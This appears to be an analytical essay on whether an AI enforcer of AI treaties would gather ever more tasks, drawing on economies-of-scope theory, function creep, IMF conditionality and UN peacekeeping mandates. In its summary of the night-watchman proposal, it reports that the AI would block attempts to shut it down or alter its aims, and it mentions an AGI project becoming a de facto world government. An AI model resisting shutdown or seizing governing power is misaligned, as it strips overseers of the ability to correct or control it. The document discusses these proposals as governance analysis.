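# Low marginal cost of new tasks as a pull toward expanding AI enforcers

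## The narrow AI enforcer and the argument that its tasks will multiply

Some proposals for living safely with very advanced AI have an AI do part of the enforcement. An AI enforcer is an AI system, or an agency run mainly by AI, with the authority and the means to make others obey a set of rules. Its principals are the people, states or bodies that assign its tasks. Its mandate is the list of tasks and powers they have given it, which they can change. A narrow mandate covers one purpose, such as stopping anyone from building forbidden AI systems.

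A narrow AI enforcer is appealing in large part because a government that would never submit to rule by an AI might accept one that does a single job. But public bodies that do their work well tend to be given more of it, and a general-purpose AI could perhaps take on a related job at almost no extra cost. If so, its mandate may grow even if the AI never seeks a broader one.

### Two proposals

Under a proposal called "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that AI has made far more capable, would use its lead to stop anyone else from building a rival. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's word for a sovereign strong enough to keep order. The first developer might set up the enforcer alone, or several powers might agree on it because they fear a world of competing systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a global enforcement agency of this sort in his book *Superintelligence*,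 and Samuel Hammond explored the idea in the essay series *AI and Leviathan*. Bertrand Russell suggested something similar for the atomic bomb in 1945, arguing that the United States could use its temporary monopoly to insist on disarmament nearly everywhere else.

On a strict reading, the Leviathan's one task is to enforce a ban on rivals. Its proponents also describe its aim as "existential security", a state in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible. This aim is much wider, because an AI that helps a terrorist design a virus threatens existential security too. The range of the Leviathan's tasks would depend largely on which aim the founders wrote into its mandate.

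The other proposal has a longer list of duties. It comes from *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a forum post by an AI alignment researcher. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, and the night watchman comes from political theory, where Robert Nozick popularised the idea of a minimal state that protects people from violence and theft, preserves its own monopoly on force, and does little else. The post applies this idea to geopolitics. In its scenario, countries such as the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence, war is a real possibility, and researchers have more or less worked out how to build AI systems that people can trust. The leading powers then jointly build a superhuman AI with a remit "narrowly scoped to maintain world peace".

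The night watchman would stop invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would warn Russia that the attack could not succeed, and if the warning failed, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. This would require surveillance powers, which the author wants to keep minimally intrusive. The night watchman would also prevent training runs that might produce rival superintelligences, or else audit the resulting systems. It would keep improving itself so that the limit on how capable other AIs may be could rise, and it might earn money in the world economy to pay for this. Finally, it would block attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance.

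The duties so far all serve the first one, but the remaining three are less closely connected to it. The night watchman would stop premature claims to space. The author imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other powers parts of Canada and receives the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody today should honour such a treaty, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving up. The AI would also prevent other kinds of "lock-in", in which arrangements become permanent too early, such as AI-enforced authoritarianism. Finally, it would prevent underhanded negotiation. For example, the United States could not press Muslim countries into a deal by threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad.

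That is very different from stopping tanks at the Polish border. One commenter complained that the post "smuggles in concepts beyond the night watchman", and pointed out that most bargaining uses some leverage, so a ban on underhanded tactics has no clear boundary. Another thought one mandate could plausibly cover both rival AI and bioweapons, but that including general peacekeeping made everything more complicated.

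One person drew up the whole list before any such AI existed, so it is not strictly mission creep. The author also means the role to stay limited, would let the duties change only by consensus of the major powers, and considers dividing the work among several systems. But even this attempt to describe a minimal job produced seven duties in a few pages, each with a respectable reason, and governments would have many more reasons to add to the list.

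The narrow job also requires powers close to those of a government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, suggests that the first project to build AGI (roughly, AI with human-level ability across the board) may become a de facto world government after a large enough jump in capability. Such a project might disarm other militaries without bloodshed, stop anyone else from developing superintelligence, and seize the resources of space. The night watchman would need much the same abilities for its duties, and the text of its mandate is most of what keeps it from being a government.

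### New uses, new tasks, and who asks for them

Mission creep is the gradual growth of a body's tasks beyond its original purpose. Babb and Buira (2004), in *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective*, describe it as the "systematic shifting of organizational activities away from original mandates". Function creep is the related term for technology. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each extension looks like a continuation of existing use, but together they change what the system is for. Koops distinguishes function creep from ordinary innovation on the grounds that people do not acknowledge the change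 as a transformation, so the discussion it calls for does not take place.

People often use "mission creep" and "function creep" interchangeably. EFF, the American digital-rights group, uses "mission creep" to describe police technology that is sold as a way to prevent heinous crimes but ends up being used to enforce traffic rules and track protesters. Under the stricter usage, this is function creep, at least until the tasks of the police change as well.

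The distinction between the terms matters because new uses for a machine can bring new tasks for the people who run it. *Mobility, control and technology in border areas* (Dekkers, 2019) follows such a case on Dutch motorways. In August 2012 the Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, the force responsible for migration control, introduced a smart camera system called Amigo-boras to help officers choose vehicles for spot checks against irregular migration, human smuggling and identity fraud. The responsible minister told parliament that there would be no automated connection to databases. In the same year he said that the government was looking into uses for crime control. From 28 January 2016 the force could use the cameras against a wide range of crimes, and one interviewee's list included money laundering, child sex tourism and stolen vehicles. The agreement with the police contained no fixed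 list of crimes, so that more could be added later without a new agreement.

The cameras had gained new functions, and Dekkers argues that this gave the checks new goals, although the officers' legal powers stayed the same. The officers had wanted to use the cameras more widely for years. "The thing cost millions and we don't use it," one complained. But politicians and policy-makers made the decisions. Two interviewees added that wider use had been intended from the start, and that a narrow focus had made it easier to get the system through parliament. Some of the apparent function creep may therefore have been planned.

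With an AI enforcer, there is little separation between the machine and the enforcement body, because the same system collects the data and acts on them. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, Arif Kornweitz argues that function creep is how algorithmic systems normally operate rather than an exception, because the possibility of adding functions is one of their core features. If Kornweitz is right, an AI enforcer is a body with powers of compulsion that will normally acquire new uses.

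Mission creep can start with the body or with its principals. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in balance-of-payments trouble, seems to have had both kinds. Its founding articles of 1944 did not provide for attaching policy conditions to loans. Babb and Buira trace the first conditions partly to the Fund's own need for a role, since the United States was blocking loans without strict conditions and drawings on the Fund had fallen to zero in 1950. The conditions later reached deep into national economies. The average programme contained 2 formal requirements for structural reform in 1987 and 16 in 1997, and measures against money laundering and terrorist financing followed. Babb and Buira blame this later growth mainly on the US Treasury and call it "mission push". One of their reasons is that the Fund's staff showed little sign of knowing anything about terrorism,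 so they are unlikely to have sought the work.

As they admit, the evidence is circumstantial because the internal discussions are not public. They also note that in the 1980s the Fund's own staff brought many proposals for structural conditions to its board. In a human organisation, outside pressure to expand is hard to separate from the staff's own desire to do so.

Demand-driven creep is mission creep that happens because principals ask for more. The night-watchman proposal assumes a trustworthy AI, which would not scheme for wider powers, but its principals could still choose to widen them. If anything, they would be more tempted to give new tasks to an enforcer that is reliable and obedient. One commenter on the night-watchman post suggested that an AI investigator whose only job was to find self-replicating weapons, such as engineered viruses, could search far more widely than police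 are allowed to, because its operators could wipe its memory of everything unrelated. Another replied that even if such searches start out honest, the precedent makes it tempting to use them for other purposes, though a sufficiently transparent AI might lessen the problem.

### A treaty enforcer and its next four tasks

Suppose that a group of states signs a treaty against training AI systems above a certain size, and builds an AI enforcer to uphold it. The enforcer's mandate is limited to monitoring data centres and stopping training that breaks the treaty. It reads the data centres' power and network meters, keeps a register of advanced chips, and analyses what kind of computation the machines are running. It can order an operator to stop, and if the operator refuses, it can cut the power.

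Other agencies then start asking the enforcer for help. Customs officials ask it to find smuggled chips, which is hardly a new task because the register already shows which chips are missing. Police forces want help with criminal hacking, because attackers rent servers in the same data centres. Finance ministries in the states that tax computing notice that its data show how much computing everyone actually does. After a scare, the security ministries ask it to look for work on biological weapons, since people who design pathogens also use large AI models.

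All four tasks are adjacent, meaning that each can use data, tools, skills or authority that the enforcer already has, but some are closer than others. The tax request needs little more than the meter readings. Policing hacking requires a different analysis of the same traffic. Policing biological weapons requires knowledge of biology, and some of the evidence will be in laboratories where the enforcer has no sensors. A human inspectorate of data centres would have to hire virologists before it could start. A general-purpose AI probably already has most of the biological knowledge, so it lacks only the sensors and the permission.

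After the fourth request, the arms-control inspectorate has become something like a general police force for whatever people do on computers, even though no single request seems to change what the enforcer is.

Meanwhile, the original task would grow. As algorithms improve, people can train dangerous systems on less hardware, so a ban that once concerned a few hundred buildings starts to concern office servers and perhaps home computers. Even though the principals have added no task, the enforcer now monitors much more, and many more tasks would take little extra work to add.

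### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting such an enforcer to accumulate tasks runs as follows.

1. Principals give tasks to capable bodies that already exist.
2. When the body is human, the cost of a new task restrains them.
3. For an AI enforcer, the incremental cost of an adjacent task (what it costs to add the whole task to a body that already does others) is close to zero, and far below the stand-alone cost (what a separate body would cost for the same task).
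4. No other restraint takes the place of cost.

Therefore demand-driven creep is stronger for an AI enforcer than for any human agency.

In the invented case, a human inspectorate that received the tax request would ask for more staff. The finance ministries would have to find the money, and somebody in a budget meeting would ask why arms inspectors should be collecting taxes. Cost therefore restrains principals both by making the task less attractive and by giving people an occasion to object. With the AI enforcer, the same request might require only a change to its instructions.

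The conclusion is stronger than it needs to be. "Any human agency" includes agencies with loose budgets and eager political patrons, and one of those might well take on tasks faster than a closely guarded AI. Comparing the AI with a human agency that has the same job and the same principals would be easier to defend, and the conclusion would still be worrying enough.

Premise 1 is false if principals usually prefer to create a new body for a new purpose, or if they pass over existing bodies because a rival ministry controls them.

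Premise 2 fails if principals hardly notice the cost when they assign a task, for instance because they leave the body to absorb the work within its old budget. A lower cost would then remove only a weak restraint. The conditions for function creep that Dekkers collects from earlier scholars give this slight support, since a low price is not among them. The conditions are a lack of clear policy, an unmet demand, gradual change in small steps, a technology that can do more than its present job, and a change in the political climate.

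Premise 3 makes two claims, and either could be false. The added task may be expensive, because someone has to check that the enforcer does it correctly and within its limits, and someone has to deal with the people it wrongly accuses. Or the task may be cheap, but no cheaper for the existing enforcer than for a new one. Software is easy to copy, and if a second AI enforcer costs almost nothing, the principals save little by giving the task to the first.

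Premise 4 fails if something other than money restrains principals, such as a law against using data for a second purpose or a treaty that lets any one member veto a new task. Such restraints would have to last longer than the one in the Dutch case, where the minister's assurance about databases stopped holding within four years of the cameras' introduction.

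## Marginal cost, stand-alone cost and economies of scope

The third premise compares what an extra task would cost an existing enforcer with what it would cost a separate body. Economists developed tools for this comparison around 1980 to explain why so many firms make more than one product. *Economies of scope* (Panzar and Willig, 1981) set out the central idea. In a 1982 book with William Baumol, Panzar and Willig developed it into a theory of how industries are organised. The theory applies fairly well to public bodies if "product" is replaced with "task", although much of it depends on competitors, which governments lack.

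### The formulas

Let C(A) be the cost of a body that does only task A, C(B) the cost of a body that does only task B, and C(A,B) the cost of one body that does both. If a body already does A, then:

- the incremental cost of B is C(A,B) − C(A)
- the stand-alone cost of B is C(B)

Economies of scope exist when one body is cheaper than two, so that C(A,B) is less than C(A) + C(B). Their degree is the saving as a share of the joint cost:

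[C(A) + C(B) − C(A,B)] / C(A,B)

A negative result means diseconomies of scope. The numerator equals the stand-alone cost of B minus its incremental cost, so economies of scope exist exactly when adding B costs less than doing it separately.

Incremental cost is the cost of a whole task, whereas marginal cost usually means the cost of one more unit of something a body already produces. *Law Enforcement Agencies as Multiproduct Firms* (Heineke and Darrough, 1979) estimated marginal costs for about thirty medium-sized American city police departments, using four years of data between 1968 and 1973. At the average department, solving one more larceny cost about $350, and solving one more homicide, rape or assault cost about $7,570. The incremental cost of investigating larceny is what the department would save if it stopped investigating larceny altogether. The pull toward giving an AI enforcer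 a new task depends on that task's incremental cost.

### Where the savings come from

Panzar and Willig showed that one body can do two tasks more cheaply than two separate bodies only if the tasks share some input. A factory can stamp two products with one press, and one management team can run both production lines. Knowledge is the most convenient input to share because using it for one task leaves no less of it for another, whereas a press can stamp only one thing at a time.

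In *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs*, Koh and Raval (2025) measured how much sharing inputs is worth to manufacturers. They used surveys from the 1970s in which the US Federal Trade Commission required more than 400 large firms to report their spending on each line of business separately from their spending on the firm as a whole. Two-thirds of the firms reported shared inputs. In the average line of business that had them, shared spending on management and marketing was 3.7 times the line's own spending on them.

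Even so, Koh and Raval estimate that halving shared inputs would lower a firm's revenue by only 3.4% on average. The loss rises from 2.3% for firms with two or three lines to 4.0% for those with ten or more. The loss is small partly because firms can replace shared inputs with a line's own fairly easily. Koh and Raval also simulated mergers between firms with no lines in common, which is roughly like a government giving a body a whole set of unfamiliar tasks. Pooling the shared inputs raised total revenue by 1.5% to 2.4%.

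These figures are changes in revenue, so they do not convert directly into the cost ratio above, and a 1970s glassmaker is very different from an AI with access to every data centre. But they suggest that economies of scope are usually modest. Anyone who expects huge ones from an AI is assuming that it differs a lot from ordinary organisations.

The evidence for public bodies is more limited. Heineke and Darrough tested whether the cost of solving each type of crime can be calculated separately, and rejected that hypothesis. The cost of solving burglaries depends on how many robberies and car thefts a department also solves. However, the test does not show that combining the work saves money, and the departments failed another test of whether they minimized costs, which the dollar figures assume. Miyazaki (2021), in *Economies of Scope and Local Government Expenditure*, notes that there is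 little evidence for or against economies of scope in general-purpose local governments.

Some of the apparent gain from combining tasks may also come from the size of the body doing them rather than from how well the tasks fit together. Chavas and Kim, in *Measurement and Sources of Economies of Scope*, split the total gain into four parts, one of which reflects economies of scale. In a large body, that part may account for most of the gain.

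### When an extra task raises costs

Shared inputs can become congested. In the police data, solving one more burglary cost about $787, compared with an average of $663, so burglaries became more expensive to solve as departments solved more. Robberies became less expensive, at $585 for one more and $720 on average. An extra task that uses the same detectives would presumably make any congestion worse.

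The theory allows for this once there are more than two tasks. Mintz, in *A Note on Multiproduct Economies of Scale and Economies of Scope*, distinguishes "strong" economies of scope, where one body is cheaper than a separate body for every task, from "incremental" ones, where one body is cheaper than leaving a particular task out and giving it to someone else. His example has three tasks with volumes x, y and z, and a total cost of

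x + y + z − (xy + xz + yz)/3 + a·xyz

Combining any two tasks lowers the cost, but combining all three adds a penalty that depends on a parameter, *a*. Suppose each task has a volume of 1 and *a* is 0.8. Three separate bodies then cost 3 in total, a single body costs 2.8, and one body doing two tasks with another doing the third costs 2.67. The single body is therefore cheaper than three separate ones, but it is not the most efficient arrangement.

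Whether adding a task to an existing body lowers total cost also depends on volume. If a is 5/8, giving the third task to the body that has the other two costs slightly less than creating a separate body for it, 2.63 compared with 2.67. If all three volumes double, the single body costs 7 and the two bodies cost 4.67. Adding a task to an enforcer could therefore reduce total cost while the work is light but increase it once the work grows.

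Staff and routines can be harder to extend to new tasks than machines. *Diversification, Coordination Costs and Organizational Rigidity*, a study of American taxi and limousine firms, starts from the premise that coordinating different businesses takes effort, which reduces economies of scope, and that rigid organisations need more of this effort. Among established firms that had diversified, it attributes a 16% drop in paid miles per taxi to rigidity alone, a loss in the firms' original business. Rawley and Simcoe, in *Diversification, Diseconomies of Scope, and Vertical Contracting*, propose that firms deal with such losses by outsourcing, which suggests that a body can widen its responsibilities while doing less of the work itself.

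Tasks can also need incompatible things from the same asset. In *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012) argue that some assets belong to an organisation as a whole, however carefully it separates its divisions. Their main example is reputation. IBM's separate personal computer division grew into a $4 billion business and would have been the world's third-largest computer company on its own. But it still shared IBM's name and reputation with the mainframe business, and the two sides wanted to use them differently. Bresnahan and his co-authors blame the resulting conflicts for errors that made IBM lose its power to set standards for the PC. By their account IBM was very well managed, so better managers would not have removed the problem.

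An enforcer's reputation could be just as hard to divide among its tasks. A data-centre operator who cooperates with an arms inspector may cooperate less once the inspector also works for the tax office.

In advertising, conflicts between clients push agencies to spread too widely. By custom an agency may not serve two competing clients, so to grow it has to find clients in new industries, who often want to advertise in different media. *Costs, Institutional Mobility Barriers, and Market Structure* (Silk and Berndt, 1994) estimated the costs of 401 American agencies in 1987. Relatively small agencies could already get the benefits of combining media, while the results for large agencies were consistent with the prediction that they had diversified too far.

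*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) found a similar problem in government, where US federal agencies with more programmes perform worse. This correlation may not be causal, because politicians may give the most awkward combinations of work to the same few agencies. Carrigan's earlier book, *Structured to Fail?* (2017), argued that giving a regulator a competing mission can sometimes be better than splitting the two missions between agencies.

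### Whether a task is done, and who does it

The argument for creep tends to merge principals' decision about whether a task is worth doing with their decision about which body should do it. A fall in incremental cost can affect both, but in different ways.

Let r be the largest extra cost that principals would accept to keep a task out of the existing body's hands and so avoid concentrating power there. It could be negative if ministers prefer dealing with a single office.

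Principals give the task to the existing body if

incremental cost + r < stand-alone cost

This is the same as requiring the total saving, C(A) + C(B) − C(A,B), to be larger than r. The task goes ahead if its value is greater than the incremental cost plus r or the stand-alone cost, whichever is lower.

Principals order a task only if the lower of its marginal and stand-alone costs is low enough, and the gap between the two determines whether they give it to an existing enforcer or a separate body. If both costs fall together, principals will order more enforcement but have no new reason to give it to the same body.

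The rule describes principals who weigh costs sensibly, and real ones may not. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, distinguished the cheapest way to organise an industry from the way that actually emerges. He showed that the two coincide in a perfectly contestable market, where newcomers can enter without any handicap and leave without loss, because they could undercut a wasteful incumbent. He guessed that real markets come reasonably close. But nobody can start a rival police force to undercut a wasteful one, so an enforcement task can stay with the wrong body for a long time.

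The body's own spending can also distort the comparison. In regulated industries, a common rule lets a monopolist enter a competitive market if its price there covers the incremental cost. Baseman, in a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, argued that this rule can let the monopolist take over the new market even when combining the two businesses is inefficient. Suppose task A could be done alone for 100, but the body buys more elaborate equipment and spends 130. Adding task B then costs only 40, compared with 60 for a separate body, so expanding the existing body looks cheaper. But the total is now 170, while two separate bodies with modest equipment would have done both tasks for 160.

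If a government equips a narrow enforcer far beyond its needs, later tasks will look cheap because the first task's budget has already paid for the equipment. The Dutch motorway cameras may have been an example, if officials planned the wider use from the start.

Two tasks can use the same asset without belonging to the same organisation. A commenter on Knowledge Problem's blog post *Economies of Scope Are Underappreciated* gives the example of shops in a mall, which share parking, security and maintenance while remaining separate firms, but adds that renting out spare capacity is usually too expensive. *Towards an Economic Theory of the Multiproduct Firm* (Teece, 2003) argues that firms diversify because selling the services of their specialised assets to others would cost too much. Much of what they know is tacit, or unwritten, which makes it hard to sell. Where sharing costs little, this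 reason for putting both tasks in one organisation no longer applies.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an enforcer already does task A and its principals consider 100 further tasks, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Each would cost the same as task B, and the principals judge each as if it were the only addition. They set r at 5.

| | Human agency | AI whose assets cannot be shared with another body | AI whose assets can be shared |
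|---|---|---|---|
| C(A) | 100 | 51 | 3 |
| C(B), the stand-alone cost | 60 | 51 | 3 |
| C(A,B) | 140 | 52 | 4 |
| Incremental cost of B | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Saving from using one body | 20 | 50 | 2 |
| Degree of scope economies | 14% | 96% | 50% |
| Tasks added | 55 | 94 | 97 |
| Who does them | the existing agency | the existing AI | separate bodies |

An extra task costs the human agency 45 (40 plus 5), while a separate body would cost 60. The agency therefore gets the 55 tasks worth more than 45. Forty of these are worth more than 60, so the principals would have created a separate body for them anyway. The other 15 go ahead only because the agency exists.

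Now suppose that an AI enforcer needs sensors and data access costing 50, plus 1 for each task, and that no other body can use its equipment. An extra task costs 1 plus 5 if the existing AI takes it on, and 51 if a new body does, because the new body has to buy its own sensors and data access. The AI therefore gets all 94 tasks worth more than 6, though only 49 of them would have justified a separate body. People who worry about creep have this case in mind.

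In the last case, other bodies can use 48 of the 50 units' worth of equipment. The principals pay for that part once, whoever does the work, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A separate body for one task then costs 3, which is 2 to set it up and 1 for the task. Adding the task to the existing AI still costs only 1, but r raises the total to 6. The principals approve the 97 tasks worth more than 3 and give none of them to the existing AI.

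The incremental cost is 1 for both AIs, yet one gains 94 tasks and the other gains none. Low incremental cost alone predicts more enforcement, not a bigger enforcer. To predict a bigger enforcer, one also has to show that a separate body would find the same task expensive. (People might dislike 97 new AI enforcers too, but that is a different complaint.)

The percentage for economies of scope is a poor guide to who gets the work. The human agency has economies of scope of only 14% and gets its tasks, while the AI with shareable assets has 50% and does not. The AI's costs are so small that even a mild dislike of concentrated power outweighs saving half of them.

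The human agency keeps its advantage as long as r is below 20. The threshold is 50 for the AI with unshareable assets and only 2 for the AI with shareable assets. Principals who feared an AI enforcer enough to set r at 55 would give it no new tasks, even if its equipment were impossible to share. They would instead pay 51 for a separate body for each task, and would approve 49 tasks.

A constant r also somewhat favors the argument for creep, because principals would probably worry more about the fiftieth task than about the first. If r instead starts at 5 and rises by 1 with each task the body receives, and the most valuable tasks come first, the human agency stops at 15 extra tasks and the AI with unshareable assets stops at 45. The AI still gains three times as many tasks as the human agency, but less than half of the 94 it would gain with a constant r.

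Judging each task separately has the opposite bias when several tasks need the same new asset. Suppose the treaty enforcer needs laboratory sensors costing 80 to look for biological weapons, and the same sensors could find illegal drug production. If each task is worth 60, neither alone justifies buying the sensors, but the two together do. Nehring and Puppe's *Modelling Cost Complementarities* shows that savings from shared inputs shrink as a body's range of tasks grows, because the body has often already bought the input for other tasks. A third laboratory task would not strengthen the case for buying the sensors, but somebody would surely propose one because it would add almost no cost.

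## How principals load tasks onto existing bodies

In the worked example, the principals compare an existing body with a separate one for each task they consider, but real governments may skip that comparison. Premise 1 is that governments give tasks to capable bodies that already exist. Political scientists have one theory of why capable bodies attract work and another of why existing bodies do. The growth of United Nations peacekeeping mandates over decades suggests that whether a body already exists matters more than how capable it is.

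### What politicians gain from a capable agency

Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004) analyses countries whose officials are not very competent. In its model, such officials have less reason to comply with legislation, so politicians get less of what they want by delegating to them. In a related chapter on the United States, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, they ask how an agency's competence affects whether politicians adopt new programmes.

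The chapter treats policies as points on a line. A legislature passes a bill that limits what an agency may do, a president signs or vetoes it, and the agency then aims at a point. It can miss by any distance up to Ω, so a small Ω means a capable agency. Each politician's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and the politician's preferred point.

An agency's errors make new programmes less valuable. Suppose the legislature, the president and the agency all want the same outcome, and nobody else can affect the result. If the agency can miss by as much as Ω, its average squared error is Ω²/6, so the politicians act only when the current situation is more than Ω/√6, or about 0.41Ω, away from what they want. They ignore any problem smaller than about 4 if the agency can miss by as much as 10, but act on anything larger than about 0.4 if it can miss by only 1. They therefore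 give the more accurate agency tasks that were not worth giving to the less accurate one.

Competence also makes an agency easier to control. An agency that disagrees with politicians weighs its own preferences against the risk of being penalized for breaking the limits they set. If its work is erratic, it will sometimes break those limits even when it tries to obey, and moving a little closer to the policy it prefers adds little to the risk. Straying adds more to the risk for a precise agency. Politicians can therefore give a precise agency detailed instructions and expect it to follow them, which is another reason to delegate.

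Huber and McCarty illustrate this with American history. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1883 began to replace political patronage with a professional civil service. In the ten years before the act, each Congress made an average of about 240 changes to the federal legal code. By 1920 the act covered 80% of federal workers, and the average had risen above 1,300. They warn that this is not hard evidence that better officials caused the extra legislation.

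The model leaves out the agency's running costs. A capable agency attracts tasks because it makes fewer mistakes and follows instructions, even if it costs as much as a bad one. An accurate and obedient AI enforcer would therefore attract tasks for reasons unrelated to low incremental cost. But the model contains only one agency, so the politicians decide only whether to act, not which body should do the work. They would be just as willing to give the task to an equally capable new agency.

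### Why states try existing institutions first

In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2013) assume that states deciding where to take a new problem start from the institutions they already have and stop at the first option that is good enough. A perfectly rational state would instead look ahead to the consequences of every option and work backwards to the best one.

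Their theory puts the options in a fixed order:

1. **Use** the institution that obviously covers the problem. States quickly refer a new virus to the World Health Organization.
2. **Select** one of several institutions that might cover it. Two North American countries with a trade dispute could take it to a regional body or to the World Trade Organization.
3. **Change** an institution's basic rules, for instance by revising its founding treaty.
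4. **Create** a new institution, which states do rarely and mostly after a breakdown or major crisis, as they did after the Second World War.

One of the book's cases shows how slow the last step can be. By the middle of the nineteenth century, merchants were calling for a way to settle international trade disputes in Egypt. The trading nations negotiated at length, and the resulting Mixed Courts did not open until 1876. Once the courts existed, states and merchants kept using them. The number of judges rose from 25 to 70, and by the mid-1920s they were deciding nearly 24,000 cases a year. (This was more of the same work, so it was growth without mission creep.)

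In the invented treaty case, the customs officials' request for help with smuggled chips would count as use, because it fits the enforcer's existing job. A search for biological weapons would probably require a change to the treaty. States would consider both use and change before creating a new inspectorate.

A state that stops at the first acceptable option never works out the stand-alone cost, so it might give the existing enforcer a task that a separate body could do more cheaply. A dislike of concentrated power would also matter less than in the worked example, because it would affect the choice only if it made the existing enforcer unacceptable.

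Jupille and his co-authors built the theory for commerce but expect it to apply more widely. It depends on new institutions being difficult and risky to create, so it would be less convincing where states can set one up easily. But it describes international security fairly well. One of its own examples is that a global security threat usually goes first to the UN Security Council.

### From two tasks to 209

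The Security Council, which has 15 member states, sets the tasks of UN peacekeeping missions. During the Cold War, it gave the mission in Cyprus a one-paragraph mandate, mainly to prevent renewed fighting and help restore law and order. In *Decorating the "Christmas Tree"*, Oksamytna and Lundgren (2021) contrast this with the fourteen-page mandate of the mission in the Central African Republic. That mission had to protect civilians, coordinate election assistance, extend the state's authority, monitor human rights, help reform the security forces, and support national and local mediation.

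UN diplomats call mandates overloaded with tasks "Christmas tree mandates" because everyone in the negotiations hangs something on them. In March 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Security Council to stop producing them. "Christmas is over," he said, adding that the mission in South Sudan could not possibly carry out its 209 mandated tasks. *Is Christmas Really Over?*, published by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, records that he also called for an end to "mandate inflation".

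The figure of 209 is much higher than researchers' counts. *Mandate Complexity and United Nations Peacekeeping Contributions* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2025) uses a dataset in which missions had between 1 and 33 tasks, with the mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo reaching 33 in 2009–10. The dataset counts broad responsibilities, such as monitoring a ceasefire or protecting human rights, and some narrower ones, such as monitoring a buffer zone. Guterres's figure presumably includes every separate instruction in the mandate. An order to protect civilians by patrolling camps, deterring attacks and reporting threats might count as one task in the dataset and three in his total.

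Comparing two tasks in Cyprus with 209 in South Sudan exaggerates the growth, because the Cyprus figure counts only main purposes. Oksamytna and Lundgren used one method throughout and found a smaller increase. UN officials typically recommended about five to ten tasks for a new mission in the 1990s and early 2000s, and twelve to twenty from 2003 onwards. Peacebuilding, or improving the long-term conditions for peace through work such as reforming the courts, grew from 41% of tasks in the 1990s to 52% in the 2010s, while conventional peacekeeping fell from 50% to 38%.

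Each mission is formally a new body, so much of this growth took place between missions rather than within them. But the peacekeeping system continued from one mission to the next, with the same Council assigning tasks and the same UN department planning the missions. When states wanted someone to reform a country's courts or help run its elections, they often added the job to a peacekeeping mandate.

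This fits the theory that states use existing institutions first, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that capable bodies attract tasks, since the Council gave the South Sudan mission far more than the head of the UN thought it could do. The politicians in Huber and McCarty's model care only about the policy outcome, whereas Council members may also want to show that they have responded to a crisis. Adding a task to a mandate does that even if the mission never carries it out.

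### Who asked for the extra tasks

The growth of mandates would be demand-driven if the Council wanted the extra tasks, and self-driven if the UN's own staff did. The Secretariat, where those staff work, recommends a mandate before the Council writes it and then runs the mission. Its officials have reason to want more tasks, because a bigger mandate can justify a bigger budget and more posts, but also reason to want fewer, because people blame them first when a mission fails.

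Oksamytna and Lundgren compared the Secretariat's recommendations with the Council's resolutions for 19 missions launched between 1998 and 2014. The Secretariat proposed 238 tasks. The Council adopted 212 of them (89%), rejected 26, and added 24 of its own, leaving the total almost unchanged at 236.

Oksamytna and Lundgren conclude that the Council was mainly responsible for the shape of modern peacekeeping, partly because it was warier of new kinds of task when the Secretariat proposed them but was willing to introduce new kinds itself. They reach this conclusion although the results don't suggest that the Council was forcing work on a reluctant Secretariat, in which case it would have added many tasks and rejected few. Nor do the results suggest that it was holding back an ambitious Secretariat, since it would then have added few tasks and rejected many.

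Their own figures seem to fit shared responsibility better. The Secretariat proposed 26 tasks that had never appeared in a mandate, and the Council accepted 20 of them. Only about seven of the 24 tasks the Council added were new in this sense. So roughly three-quarters of the new tasks that reached a mandate first appeared in a Secretariat report.

That does not prove the Secretariat wanted them first, because its officials try to anticipate what the Council will accept, and Council members can press them privately before a report comes out. The same difficulty arose with the International Monetary Fund. The study also covers only the first mandate of each mission, so it leaves out the tasks the Council added later, which would be the closest match to mission creep.

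The Council and the Secretariat differed over which tasks they wanted. The Council rejected 12% of the peacebuilding tasks that the Secretariat proposed, but only 6% of the conventional peacekeeping tasks. It turned down support for early economic and social recovery in four of nine cases. Peacebuilding is slow and expensive, which may explain the reluctance. The tasks the Council added included protecting civilians, protecting women and keeping refugees safe, each of which it added twice. These tasks may require soldiers to use force, and some UN officials disliked the trend. Jean-Marie Guéhenno, a former head of UN peacekeeping, objected to treating peacekeepers as a "SWAT team" for the world's bad neighbourhoods.

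Six additions are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that principals can want more coercion than the enforcing body's staff do.

### Who writes the mandate and who carries it out

The Council has no troops of its own. Member states volunteer soldiers and police, and the UN pays them a monthly amount for each person they send. Three Western democracies, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, usually draft the mandates, a role diplomats call "holding the pen". France and the United States drafted more than two-thirds of the resolutions for the 19 missions that Oksamytna and Lundgren studied.

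Other countries send most of the peacekeepers. Hultman and colleagues examined contributions by all UN members from 1990 to 2022 and found that non-democracies have contributed more than democracies every year since 2002. They tested whether the gap depends on the number of tasks in the mandate, controlling for each country's wealth, population and military size, the mission's earlier deaths, and general trends over time.

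Democracies and non-democracies sent similar numbers of peacekeepers to missions with few tasks. The difference became statistically significant at 18 tasks. For missions with 30 or more, the model predicts that a non-democracy will contribute 2.8 to 3.2 times as many people as a democracy. Among countries that had already sent peacekeepers somewhere, the ratio was about two to one.

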